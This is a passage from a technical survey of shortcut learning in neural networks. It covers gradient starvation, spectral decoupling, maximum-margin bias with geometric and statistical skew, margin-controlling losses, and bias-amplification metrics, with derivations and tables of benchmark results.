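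dα/dt = η[log((1 − α)/α) − (1/τ)US²Uᵀα],

where α is now the vector of all the weights. If US²Uᵀ has entries off its diagonal, the weight of one example depends on the weights of others. This path is not the path of ordinary training, but it ends at the same solution.

Pezeshki and colleagues define starvation at that solution. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger reduces the network's final response to j, or dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0. Their main theorem concerns two features with s₁ > s₂ and the matrix

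U = [√(1 − δ²), −δ; δ, √(1 − δ²)],

where the semicolon separates the rows and δ is small and positive. Feature 1 mainly affects the first example, but it also slightly raises the margin of the second. Strengthening it therefore lowers the second example's weight, and that example is the main source of the gradient for feature 2. The theorem states that the final response to feature 2 falls.

In a numerical check with a larger coupling (δ = 0.6) and s₂ held at 2, the response to feature 2 fell as the strength of feature 1, s₁, rose from 2 to 6.

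The derivative in the proof is proportional to −δ, so its sign depends on the sign of the coupling. If feature 1 lowered the margin of the second example, as a shortcut does on a minority example, strengthening feature 1 would instead increase the response to feature 2, which is consistent with the weights calculated above. The theorem therefore describes what happens on the majority.

The theorem's central assumption is that U is close to the identity matrix, which ties each feature mostly to its own example or, in a looser reading, to its own block of examples. Puli and colleagues object that this assumption fails even in a simple linear task with a shortcut. A shortcut that nearly all examples share does not fit this pattern. The general mechanism may still operate in such data, but the theorem does not prove that it does.

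### The two-moons example

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a two-layer ReLU network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points in a plane. In one arrangement, no straight line could separate the crescents, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could separate them with a margin of only 0.1. This time the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to the data.

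Neither longer training nor weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation or the Adam optimiser restored the curved boundary. In the first arrangement, the points that the horizontal coordinate misclassified maintained a gradient for learning the vertical coordinate, but the shift removed those errors. When a network has learned a shortcut, the minority examples that the shortcut misclassifies likewise maintain a gradient for learning the core feature.

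### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

Σ log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (τ/2) Σ f(x_i)².

In the dual problem, S² then cancels out and each example's weight follows its own equation:

dα_i/dt = η[log((1 − α_i)/α_i) − α_i/τ].

This step requires the network to be able to produce any set of outputs on the training examples, but it does not need the small coupling assumed in the theorem. The equation is the same for every example, so every margin m ends at the same value, where 1/(1 + e^m) = τm. For τ = 0.1, that value is about 1.63. The network can no longer reduce the loss by becoming ever more confident on the majority.

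Puli and colleagues think the penalty works because it encourages equal margins. A core feature that determines the label can give every example the same margin, whereas relying on the shortcut makes margins larger on majority examples than on minority ones. They prove that in their linear task, with fewer parameters than examples, a classifier with equal positive margins on all training examples must use only the core feature. The proof does not apply to deep networks, because an overparameterised network can also equalise its margins by memorising examples.

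The penalty weakens a network's reliance on the shortcut but does not remove it, as the experiments of Pezeshki and colleagues on Colored MNIST show. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in testing. When they removed the digits and left only the colour, networks trained with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both had learned to use colour. But the ordinary network made its predictions with near certainty and the penalised one with much less confidence, so the digit's shape, when present, could outweigh the colour.

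Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested the method independently in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*. The table combines their results with those of the two other groups. CivilComments is a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, in which mentions of demographic groups are the shortcut. GQA is a set of questions about images.

| Source | Dataset | Measure | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
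|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pezeshki and colleagues | Colored MNIST | Accuracy with colour reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Pezeshki and colleagues | CelebA | Worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |
| Puli and colleagues | CelebA | Worst group | 72.8% | 81.4% |
| Puli and colleagues | Waterbirds | Worst group | 70.8% | 80.5% |
| Puli and colleagues | CivilComments | Worst group | 60.1% | 69.9% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | CelebA | Mean over groups | 80.3% | 88.6% |
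| Shrestha and colleagues | Biased MNIST | Mean over groups | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| Shrestha and colleagues | GQA | Mean over groups | 44.8% | 46.9% |

The gain on CelebA shrinks from 43 points to 9 against the better-tuned baseline of Puli and colleagues. For CelebA, Pezeshki and colleagues used a modified penalty that pulls outputs towards a chosen value instead of zero. They tuned two numbers for each class to maximize worst-group accuracy. Non-blond images outnumber blond ones by more than five to one, so part of the improvement may come from correcting that imbalance. On Colored MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the method on the test distribution, and they caution that the result shows only that the penalty can control which features a network learns.

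Biased MNIST is a harder test because seven attributes, including the background colour and the digit's position, are correlated with the correct digit. Spectral decoupling gave no improvement there. This is not too surprising, since the penalty does not distinguish a core feature from another shortcut.

*Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) found that accuracy was 8.5 points higher with spectral decoupling than with weight decay on data with an artificial dominant feature. However, the method was tuned on the test set, and the simple form of its penalty did not help.

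There is fairly good evidence that penalising large outputs can reduce dependence on a single known shortcut. This evidence supports the theory of starvation less strongly, because an explanation based on equal margins would predict much the same results.

### What changes under squared loss?

Pezeshki and colleagues suggest that networks trained with squared loss may be more robust because they do not suffer from starvation. This is right for features as they define them, the columns of U, which are perpendicular and so are learned independently under squared loss. But the core feature and the shortcut are correlated, so one can interfere with the other.

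With the same output, c·y + s·a, and a loss of half the squared error, the gradient for c starts at 1. If the network first learns only the shortcut, s settles at 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.1 on the majority and 1.9 on the minority. The gradient for c is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.19. Under both this loss and logistic loss, the gradient falls to 4ρ(1 − ρ), or 19%, of its initial value, and half of what remains comes from the minority.

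So squared loss also has the initial slowdown, even though it has no saturating weight. Under squared loss, however, s later falls back to zero as c approaches 1, whereas under logistic loss c grows without limit and s falls only from 2.94 to about 1.47.

### Is starvation a delay or a permanent loss?

In this two-number model, the gradient for c is always positive, so starvation can only delay learning of the core feature. The table shows how long the delay lasts for ρ = 0.05, assuming the network adjusts s to its best value at every moment. Time is scaled so that c grows at a rate equal to its gradient.

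| Loss | Core contribution reached | Time without the shortcut | Time with the shortcut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2.7 | 11.5 | 4.2 |
| Logistic | 3 | 22.1 | 63.3 | 2.9 |
| Squared | 0.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| Squared | 0.95 | 3.0 | 15.8 | 5.3 |

Under logistic loss, the model starts to classify the minority correctly at about time 24, and the ratio eventually falls to 2.3. A delay this size would hardly matter to someone willing to train longer.

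The shortcut holds back the core feature far more when there is no minority. Pezeshki and colleagues borrow the example of a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every game. A network that has learned to follow the arrows makes no errors from which it could learn chess. In the model, this is the case ρ = 0, where c and s always grow in a fixed proportion. If the shortcut grows nine times as fast, the core feature supplies a tenth of the margin. Under logistic loss, c then reaches 1 at time 2,200 or so, compared with 2.7 without the shortcut. The core feature still grows, but too slowly to help within a practical training time.

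Pezeshki and colleagues' definition implies a permanent loss because it compares responses at the end of training. Their solution has a finite end point only because weight decay stops the parameters from growing indefinitely. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that, in a network that learns its own features, the core feature stays suppressed when the minority share approaches zero. But they find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the core feature when the share is constant.

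A delay can also become permanent if the network fits the minority examples another way. Half of the remaining gradient for the core feature c comes from those examples. If the network memorises them and their weight also falls to 0.05, the gradient for c drops from 0.095 to 0.05. The minority then no longer limits the shortcut s, which starts to grow again. Something similar happened in the linear task of Puli and colleagues, where the model fitted the minority training examples using random noise in the inputs. After 50,000 passes through the data, its training loss was about 10⁻⁹, but it still scored below 40% when the correlation was reversed.

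## Why can the shortcut remain after the training loss is near zero?

A model can classify every training example correctly, with a loss close to zero, and still depend on the shortcut. Theory offers two explanations for linear models. Gradient descent may be approaching a classifier that uses the shortcut, or it may be approaching one that ignores the shortcut, but so slowly that the model still depends on it when training stops.

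### The maximum-margin classifier

When a linear classifier can get every training example right, many others can too, and the loss alone does not determine which one training selects. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent always selects the same one. From any starting point, and with a small enough learning rate, the weights follow

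w(t) = ŵ log t + q(t),

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder q(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets, and always grows more slowly than log t, so the direction of the weights converges to that of ŵ. Researchers call ŵ the maximum-margin classifier, because no other weight vector of the same length has a larger minimum margin.

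The result comes from the exponential tail of the loss. Once an example's margin m is large, its weight in the gradient is close to e^(−m). As the model's parameters grow, the gaps between margins grow too, so eventually only the examples with the smallest margins have much influence on the gradient. The theorem covers other smooth, decreasing losses with an exponential tail, but not squared loss.

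Minimizing the length of the weight vector therefore favors features with a large scale, because a small weight on such a feature produces a large margin. The definition of ŵ does not depend on whether a feature will still predict the label outside the training data.

### The cost of memorising the minority

Suppose the core feature is y and the shortcut is 2a, so the shortcut has twice the scale. Each of the k minority examples also contains noise of size 10 in a direction that no other example shares. For simplicity, majority examples have no noise.

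A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its squared length is 1. Another classifier puts a weight of 0.4 on the shortcut and 0.2 on the core feature. Its margin is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1 on majority examples but −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 on minority examples, which leaves a shortfall of 1.6. A weight of 0.16 on each minority example's private noise direction makes up the shortfall and adds 0.0256 to the squared length. With k minority examples, the total is 0.2 + 0.0256k, so using the shortcut and memorising the minority examples gives a smaller squared length than using the core feature alone for k up to 31.

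With 32 or more, these particular weights cost too much, but a smaller weight on the shortcut is still worthwhile. Minimising the squared length exactly gives

w_s = 0.4/(1 + 0.032k) and w_c = 1 − 2w_s,

so the shortcut weight w_s shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. A new minority example has noise in a direction the classifier has not memorised, so its margin is only w_c − 2w_s.

| Minority examples, k | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Margin on a new minority example |
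|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.22 | −0.55 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 0.49 | −0.02 |
| 31 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

With up to 18 minority examples, the classifier fits all of them and gets every new minority example wrong. The result depends on the number of minority examples, not their share of the data, because the number of majority examples does not enter the calculation. Only distinct examples count, since copying an example or giving it extra weight in the loss adds no margin constraint and leaves ŵ unchanged.

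### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues analysed a more general version of this trade-off. They compared the lengths of two weight vectors that don't use the shortcut. The first, v_all, is the shortest that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, and the second, v_min, is the shortest that does so for the minority alone. They call a large gap between these lengths a geometric skew. When v_min is much shorter than v_all, the shortest weight vector that fits all the examples with this margin uses the shortcut to help with the majority and relies on the other features mainly to fit the minority.

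For a shortcut with values ±1, the simplified form of their theorem is

1 − 2√(‖v_min‖/‖v_all‖) ≤ w_s ≤ ‖v_all‖/‖v_min‖ − 1.

If the ratio of the lengths is 0.01, the shortcut weight is at least 0.8, so reversing the shortcut on an example with a margin of 1 lowers the margin to −0.6 or less. If the ratio is 0.9, the shortcut weight is at most 0.11. The bounds are loose, but they show that the dependence on the shortcut disappears as the skew does. In the worked example, the ratio is √(k/(k + 100)), which is 0.22 for k = 5 and 0.71 for k = 100.

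To see whether real data have this skew, Nagarajan and colleagues passed handwritten digits through a layer of random ReLU units and fitted maximum-margin classifiers to samples of different sizes. The weight vectors grew longer as they added examples, and the same happened with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Fitting a small minority therefore tends to require a shorter vector than fitting the whole training set. They do not explain the growth, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult examples. If they are right, the skew does not require private noise. Using the shortcut can shorten the weight vector just by raising the margins of hard majority examples, such as a 4 that looks like a 9.

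They also use the geometric argument to interpret failures of ResNets:

- When they added a line to CIFAR-10 images, with a colour that matched the class only in training, accuracy fell by about 10% or more on the shifted test images.
- When they tinted most cat and dog pictures blue and a minority green, regardless of the animal, accuracy on all-green test pictures fell by about 20% or more.
- When they added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image and made it brighter at test time, accuracy fell by about 27% or more.

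In the second case, the tint was not correlated with the label. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute the failure to a less visible correlation between the label and a component of the difference between two colour channels. The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so the geometric account is plausible but unproven for these networks.

### Statistical skew

In the two-coordinate example of Nagarajan and colleagues, with core feature y and shortcut a, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the shortcut but gradient descent approaches it very slowly. They call this failure statistical skew, and solved the example for exponential loss, e^(−m), which behaves like logistic loss when margins are large. Starting from zero, the majority and minority margins are

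w_c + w_s = log(1 + 2(1 − ρ)t) and w_c − w_s = log(1 + 2ρt).

The shortcut weight rises towards ½ log((1 − ρ)/ρ) and never falls. Its relative importance declines only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as log t. For ρ = 0.05, the solution gives these values:

| Training time t | Loss | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Shortcut weight ÷ core weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.073 | 1.15 | 1.84 | 0.62 |
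| 100 | 0.0095 | 1.43 | 3.83 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.47 | 8.38 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 1.47 | 12.99 | 0.11 |

The ratio would not fall to 0.01 until about t = 10⁶⁴. The general theory predicts this contrast. Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, while for almost all datasets the distance from the maximum-margin direction falls only in proportion to 1/log t. A tiny loss is therefore poor evidence that the weights have reached their final direction.

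Nagarajan and colleagues extend the calculation to any linear task in which the core features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority. The shortcut's contribution, relative to that of the core features, is at most a constant times log((1 − ρ)/ρ)/log t. They also prove a lower bound that falls at the same rate. Both bounds are zero when ρ = 0.5 and increase as the minority share ρ shrinks. Unlike geometric skew, this effect depends on the minority's share, because it comes from the average direction in which the examples move the weights early in training.

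To isolate the effect in neural networks, they built a dataset with two copies of each image, one with the shortcut matching the label and one with it reversed. They then built a second dataset by repeating the matching copies until these outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so the largest achievable margin is the same for both datasets. Still, both a fully connected network on digits and a ResNet on CIFAR-10 were more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut when trained on the second dataset.

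### When the shortcut outweighs the core feature

A classifier can put positive weight on the shortcut without making errors. In the worked example with k = 31, the classifier still labels new minority examples correctly. Puli and colleagues raise this objection to the theorem on geometric skew and set out to prove that the shortcut can dominate.

In their linear perception task, the input consists of a shortcut B·a, a core feature y, and d − 2 coordinates of independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The core feature itself has no noise. The theorem concerns the maximum-margin classifier for n training examples, k of them in the minority. It states that there are constants C₁ and C₂ such that, for large enough n, the classifier satisfies B·w_s > w_c with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), provided that

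k < n/10, d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) and B > C₂√(d/k).

The shortcut then contributes more to the output than the core feature does, so accuracy on new minority examples is at most one half.

The proof constructs a classifier with a smaller weight norm than any that relies mainly on the core feature. Its noise weights are the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label and a common factor. On a minority training example, these weights raise the margin in proportion to d, because the example's own noise vector is part of the sum. A majority example's noise vector is unrelated to those in the sum, so the change in its margin is random and typically of order √(kd). If d is large compared with k, the classifier can memorise the minority examples while barely changing the margins of the majority.

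The theorem can apply to a model that is not overparameterised. The model can have fewer parameters than training examples, as long as it has many more parameters than minority examples. However, if d and k both grow in proportion to n, the condition d ≥ C₁ k log(3n) eventually fails, so the theorem does not cover arbitrarily large datasets with a fixed minority share.

In the experiment, Puli and colleagues used 1,000 examples with d = 300, B = 10 and an expected minority share of 10%. On new data, the model scored about 90% on the majority and about 30% on the minority.

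The theorem probably does not apply to this experiment. With about 100 minority examples, k log(3n) is roughly 800, so the condition on d holds only if C₁ is below about 0.4. The memorisation calculation also suggests that the maximum margin is not the whole explanation. With these numbers, the shortcut contributes about 43% of the calculated margin on majority examples and the core feature 57%, which would not push minority accuracy below one half. The calculation leaves out noise in the majority examples, which should further increase the weight norm needed for memorising. Slow convergence therefore probably accounts for part of the result, even though the training loss is tiny.

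### Losses that control the margin

Puli and colleagues conclude that training should aim for equal margins instead of the largest minimum margin. Besides spectral decoupling, they test three losses that discourage very large margins:

- The σ-damped loss applies logistic loss to m(1 − σ(m/T)) instead of m, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and T is a constant. It is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T.
- The σ-stitch loss equals logistic loss up to a margin of u. Beyond that, it replaces m with 2u − m, so the loss rises again.
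- The marg-log loss adds a penalty proportional to log(1 + f(x)²).

They compared these with ordinary training and with Just Train Twice and Correct-n-Contrast, which both use a first model's predictions to guide the training of a second. Correct-n-Contrast trains the second model to represent examples similarly if they share a label but the first model's predictions place them in different groups. The table gives worst-group accuracy. "With groups" means the researchers chose settings using validation data with group labels, and "without" means they used only class labels.

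| Method | CelebA, with groups | CelebA, without | Waterbirds, with groups | Waterbirds, without | CivilComments, with groups | CivilComments, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 60.1% | 60.7% |
| σ-damped | 79.4% | 70.8% | 78.6% | 74.8% | 69.6% | 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% | 76.7% | 75.9% | 74.5% | 67.8% | 66.0% |
| Marg-log | 82.8% | 74.2% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 68.4% | 66.8% |
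| Just Train Twice | 75.2% | 53.3% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 69.9% | 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 68.8% | 61.4% |

The new losses beat ordinary training in every column, and their advantage over the two-stage methods is clearest without group labels. But each figure is an average of only two runs, and the standard deviation for ordinary training on CelebA was 9.4 points. The losses also had separate settings for each class, so part of the gain could come from correcting class imbalance.

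The results are stronger evidence that controlling margins works in practice than that the maximum-margin explanation is correct. The best ordinary model on CelebA came from the 13th pass through the data, when its training loss was still about 0.4, far from the stage of training that the theorem describes.

### Variation within groups

Lim and colleagues accept that maximising the margin can favour the shortcut but deny that it is the only major cause. Their Proposition 3.2 concerns a linear network trained to the optimum on squared loss, which does not reward ever larger margins. The data again come from Gaussian clusters with shares π_k and means μ_k. If the means are perpendicular, the weight along the mean of a cluster labelled +1 is

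π_k‖μ_k‖/(s² + π_k‖μ_k‖²),

where s² is the average noise variance. For clusters labelled −1, the sign reverses.

In the earlier example of four clusters, each majority cluster has 47.5% of the examples and each minority cluster has 2.5%. With s² = 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for the majority clusters and 0.20 for the minority clusters. With s² = 0, all the weights are 1, so the imbalance in the weights depends on variation within the clusters. Neither longer training nor more data from the same distribution would remove this imbalance, because the formula describes the best linear predictor for the whole distribution.

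Lim and colleagues also show that spectral decoupling with a very strong penalty behaves like squared loss. The penalty keeps the outputs near zero, where logistic loss is almost a straight line, so the combined loss has nearly the same shape as squared loss with a smaller target. In the limit, the weights have the same ratios as under squared loss, so the decision boundary is the same.

Both results were checked with a two-layer ReLU network and four clusters of points in a plane. Changing the clusters' sizes tilted the decision boundary only when the clusters were spread out. With spectral decoupling at a penalty strength of 1, the boundary matched the one from squared loss. A result in the limit of a very strong penalty does not rule out a benefit from a moderate one.

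The disagreement with Puli and colleagues comes largely from different assumptions about the core feature. Suppose an input has a core coordinate equal to y plus noise and a shortcut coordinate equal to a plus noise, with ρ = 0.05. Under squared loss, if both noise variances are 0.1, the best weights are about 0.73 on the core feature and 0.23 on the shortcut. If both variances are 1, the weights are about 0.37 and 0.28. If the core coordinate has no noise, the weights are 1 and 0, however noisy the shortcut is.

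In the linear perception task, the core feature has no noise, so a model can achieve equal margins using that feature alone. In the Gaussian clusters, noise affects every direction, and the shortcut helps the model average it out. The clusters are therefore closer to the case where the shortcut is informative. Neither setup shows which assumption fits photographs better.

### Two-layer networks

The maximum-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues covers linear models. *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) extends it to a Leaky ReLU network whose hidden layer changes during training. Leaky ReLU units multiply negative values by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero. The data must be linearly separable and symmetric, meaning that for every input x the training set also contains −x with the opposite label. With N hidden units and small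 enough random initial weights, gradient flow on logistic loss converges to the maximum-margin linear classifier with probability at least 1 − 2^(−(N−1)), under some technical conditions.

The proof divides training into three phases. First, while the weights are still tiny, each hidden unit turns towards the average of y·x over the training set, or directly away from it. The network then behaves almost as if it had only two hidden units. Finally, these two units align with the maximum-margin direction. In the worked example, with ρ = 0.05, the average of y·x is 1 for the core feature and 1.8 for the shortcut, so the hidden units initially favour the shortcut.

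The final classifier can also favour the shortcut. Adding a mirror image, −x with label −y, for each data point x with label y in the worked example makes the data symmetric. The maximum-margin classifier stays the same because each point and its mirror image have the same margin. If the technical conditions hold, a two-layer network would converge to the same mixture of core feature, shortcut and memorised noise as a linear model.

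Lyu and colleagues also show that the result is fragile. They can add three examples to any linearly separable dataset so that a nonlinear boundary has the largest margin, but the network still converges to a linear one. Earlier theory for networks of this kind guarantees only that training approaches a classifier that meets certain necessary conditions for a maximum margin, and several classifiers can meet these conditions on the same dataset.

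This weakens Nagarajan and colleagues' duplication experiment as evidence for slow convergence in neural networks. Repeating majority examples doesn't change the largest achievable margin, but it changes the average of y·x and therefore the direction the hidden units take early in training. The two networks may have been approaching different classifiers, in which case longer training would not have closed the gap.

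## When does a trained model exaggerate the correlation in its data?

To decide whether a model gives the shortcut too much weight, we need to compare the correlation in the data with the correlation in the model's predictions.

### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, counted how often each activity appears with each gender. Their main dataset, imSitu, contains photographs labelled with an activity and the people and objects involved. The cook is a woman in about 66% of the training pictures of cooking. The trained model named a woman as the cook in 84% of the new pictures it labelled as cooking, so it amplified this correlation by 18 percentage points. The average amplification over all activities was 5 points. The model amplified fewer than half of the correlations, but those that were already strong grew by 7.2 points on average.

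This score can have the wrong sign, as Wang and Russakovsky (2021) show in *Directional Bias Amplification*. If we take painting as the activity in one of their numerical examples, 30 of 90 pictures of men show painting, as do 20 of 30 pictures of women. Painting is correlated with women, but most of the pictures that show painting are of men, so the score is computed as if painting were correlated with men. A model that predicts "painting" for every woman and no man then scores −0.6, as if it had reduced the bias.

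For each group, their directional score subtracts the true rate of the activity from the rate at which the model predicts it, and counts the difference as positive if it strengthens the existing correlation. Here the rate rises from 67% to 100% for women and falls from 33% to 0% for men, so the score is +0.33.

The score has a simple form for a shortcut with two equally common classes. Let e_min and e_maj be the error rates on new minority and majority examples, and assume they are the same for both classes. The amplification is then

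ρ·e_min − (1 − ρ)·e_maj.

With a minority fraction of ρ = 0.05, a model that misclassifies 40% of the minority and none of the majority scores 0.02. Its predictions agree with the shortcut 97% of the time, and the labels agree with it 95%.

This formula also shows the score's limitations. The score can never exceed ρ, so a model that uses only the shortcut scores just 0.05. Errors on the majority also offset errors on the minority, so a model that misclassifies 60% of the minority and 5% of the majority scores −0.0175, even though it is twelve times as likely to fail on a minority example. If the groups are the same size, there is no correlation to amplify, and *DPA* (2024) found in simulations that the directional score stays at zero no matter how biased the predictions are.

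The measured amplification also depends on the decision threshold. Wang and Russakovsky re-examined Zhao and colleagues' predictions on MS-COCO, a set of captioned everyday photographs. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, although the true share was 71.2%. Adjusting the threshold to match the true share reduced the original amplification score from 0.040 to 0.001. Most of the measured amplification therefore came from a general tendency to predict "man" too often.

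### Amplification by the best possible classifier

Some amplification is unavoidable for a classifier that must give a single answer. If the evidence makes one label 95% likely, the most accurate classifier gives that label every time. A classifier that follows an informative shortcut on every example for this reason already has the maximum directional score of ρ.

Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, proved a related result about classes. They define bias as the share of examples that a classifier assigns to a class, minus the share that really belong to it. No shortcut enters this definition. Their data come from two Gaussian clusters, one per class, whose means are a distance D apart, measured in units of the noise. Let p be the share of the larger class, Φ the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable, and β = −log(p/(1 − p))/D.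 The best classifier has a bias of

1 − p − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2).

If p = 0.75 and D = 0.5, the classifier assigns almost 99% of examples to the larger class, a bias of 24 points, but if D = 3, the bias is under one point. Removing the bias would lower accuracy in both cases. If the classes are equally common, the bias is zero, so any bias in a trained model must come from training on a finite sample.

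### Many weak features

Leino and colleagues looked for this avoidable kind of bias in logistic regression trained by SGD. Their artificial data had two equally common classes, one strongly predictive feature for each class, and many weak features that all pointed to the same class. With 100 to 1,000 training examples, SGD gave the weak features larger weights than the best classifier would, though the excess shrank as the training set grew. The models also predicted the class the weak features pointed to too often, especially when there were many weak features.

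Excessive weights can favour one class if the classifier's constant term does not grow in proportion. Suppose 100 weak features each have a mean of 1 in one class and 0 in the other, with a variance of 10. Ignoring the strong features, the best classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 0.1 and adds a constant of −5. It misclassifies 5.7% of each class. If training makes the weights three times too large but leaves the constant at −5, the classifier misclassifies 30% of one class and 0.4% of the other, and predicts the favoured class 65% of the time. Tripling the constant as well would remove this bias.

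Models trained by SGD had a similar bias under several losses. With L-BFGS, a different optimiser, the bias was smaller and appeared in fewer settings. The bias may therefore come from incomplete training rather than the loss. The tendency to overweight weak features is an experimental finding, not a theorem.

To reduce the bias, Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential features in each direction. When they did this in the last layer of a convolutional network that predicted the label "attractive" in CelebA, over-prediction fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. But on their synthetic data, which match the explanation most closely, the bias fell only from 24.1 points to 23.6. Each of the 1,000 features in those data is weak, but together they could separate the classes almost perfectly, so removing some of them discards useful information.

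The same tendency could make a network depend more on an image's background if the background enters the last layer as many weak features. The experiments do not test this, because they measure how often the model predicts each class, not which features it uses.

### One shared model compared with separate models

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, define amplification through errors. Let R₁ and R₂ be the expected squared errors on two groups. They train a shared model f on both groups and separate models f₁ and f₂ on one group each, then calculate

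|R₂(f) − R₁(f)| / |R₂(f₂) − R₁(f₁)|.

A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model widens the error gap between the groups. If separate models have errors of 0.30 and 0.32, and the shared model has errors of 0.31 and 0.37, the gap grows from 0.02 to 0.06, so the ratio is 3. The ratio can be large just because the separate models have almost equal errors.

In this theory, each input has d Gaussian features, and the label is a linear function of them plus noise. The groups may differ in the covariance of the features, the linear function and the amount of noise. The model forms m random linear combinations of the features and fits a weight to each by ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus λ times the squared length of the weight vector. This is a linear two-layer network with a fixed first layer, so m represents its size.

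The main theorem gives each group's test error when d, m and the number of training examples n all grow in fixed proportion. The error is the sum of a part caused by label noise and a part that would remain without it. Both parts depend on six numbers that solve a system of equations. Subramonian and colleagues identified the following regimes from plots of this solution and from simulations with almost no ridge penalty. The two groups were equally large, followed different rules, and had no shortcut.

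| Number of features d | Model size m | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Much smaller than n | About 1 |
| More than n/2 | n/2 | Below 1 |
| More than n | n | Above 1, at its peak |
| More than n | Much larger than n | Levels off above 1 |
| Close to n | Much larger than n | Far above 1 |

The changes at n/2 and n both occur because a model with just enough parameters to fit its data is very sensitive to noise. Each separate model reaches that point at m = n/2, because it is trained on half the data, and the shared model reaches it at m = n.

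Regularisation moves the ratio towards 1. With d = 0.75n, a strong penalty makes the ratio about 1 for models of any size. As the penalty weakens, the ratio generally rises above 1 if m is larger than n and falls below 1 if m is smaller. Training for a time t approximates ridge regression with λ = 1/t, so stopping early should have a similar effect to a strong penalty.

One test of the theory used a convolutional network on a version of Colored MNIST. The colours were random, but 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones had wrong labels. Models trained separately on each colour had very different errors, while a single model trained on both had similar errors on each, probably because it could learn from the cleaner red digits. The theory predicts this smaller gap. Colour was unrelated to the label, so the experiment provides no evidence about shortcuts, but it does show that unequal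 errors between groups can have other causes.

### The favoured group can change during training

The gap between groups also depends on when we measure it. In *Bias in Motion*, Jain and colleagues (2024) analysed how bias develops while SGD trains a linear model. As Subramonian and colleagues describe it, the paper identifies distinct phases and finds that the test-error curves of two groups can cross.

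A crossing can occur even when both groups are equally large and follow the same rule. Suppose the inputs of one group vary only along one direction, with variance 3, and those of the other vary only along a perpendicular direction, with variance 1. The label is the sum of the two coordinates. Under gradient flow on half the squared error, starting from zero weights, the expected squared errors are

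3e^(−3t) and e^(−t).

The group with the larger variance starts with three times the error of the other. After t ≈ 0.55 it has the smaller error, because the larger variance also makes the model learn that group's part of the rule faster. Comparing the errors at only one time can therefore give the wrong answer about which group the model will eventually fail on. This matters for methods that use an early model's errors to find the minority.

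### Larger models and memorised minorities

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* examines the effect of model size. The researchers gave each of the four groups the same total weight in the loss, then trained models of increasing size. For CelebA, they varied the width of a ResNet-10. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained network fixed, passed its output through a layer of ReLU units with random weights, and trained only the final weights. The synthetic data, in which the core feature is much noisier than the shortcut, had 3,000 examples, 10% of them from minority groups.

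| Data | Lowest worst-group error of a small model | Worst-group error of models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Over 60% for large models |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
| Synthetic | 28.5% | About 55% for very large models |

Average error fell as model size increased in all three cases. The small models could not fit every example, and misclassifying the heavily weighted minority would have greatly increased their training loss. The large models fitted the minority training examples perfectly but failed on new ones.

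To test the cause, the researchers replaced the shortcut in the synthetic data with noise, and the largest models then had the lowest worst-group error. Larger models also did better when the four groups were the same size, or when the shortcut was much noisier than the core feature.

These results qualify the claim that memorisation is harmful, which Bayat and colleagues (2024) discuss in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*. The large models still memorised noisy examples after the shortcut was gone, but they generalised well. Memorisation was harmful when it let a model keep using the shortcut without incurring training loss on minority examples.

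The theorem in *An Investigation* covers linear models whose input has one core feature, one shortcut and N coordinates of pure noise. The cost of memorising again decides the outcome, as in the maximum-margin example above, but the core feature is now noisy. A classifier that relies on it has to memorise a constant fraction of all n examples, so its squared weight length grows with n. One that relies on the shortcut has to memorise only the minority. The theorem assumes:

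- a minority share of at most 1/2001, with at least 100 minority examples;
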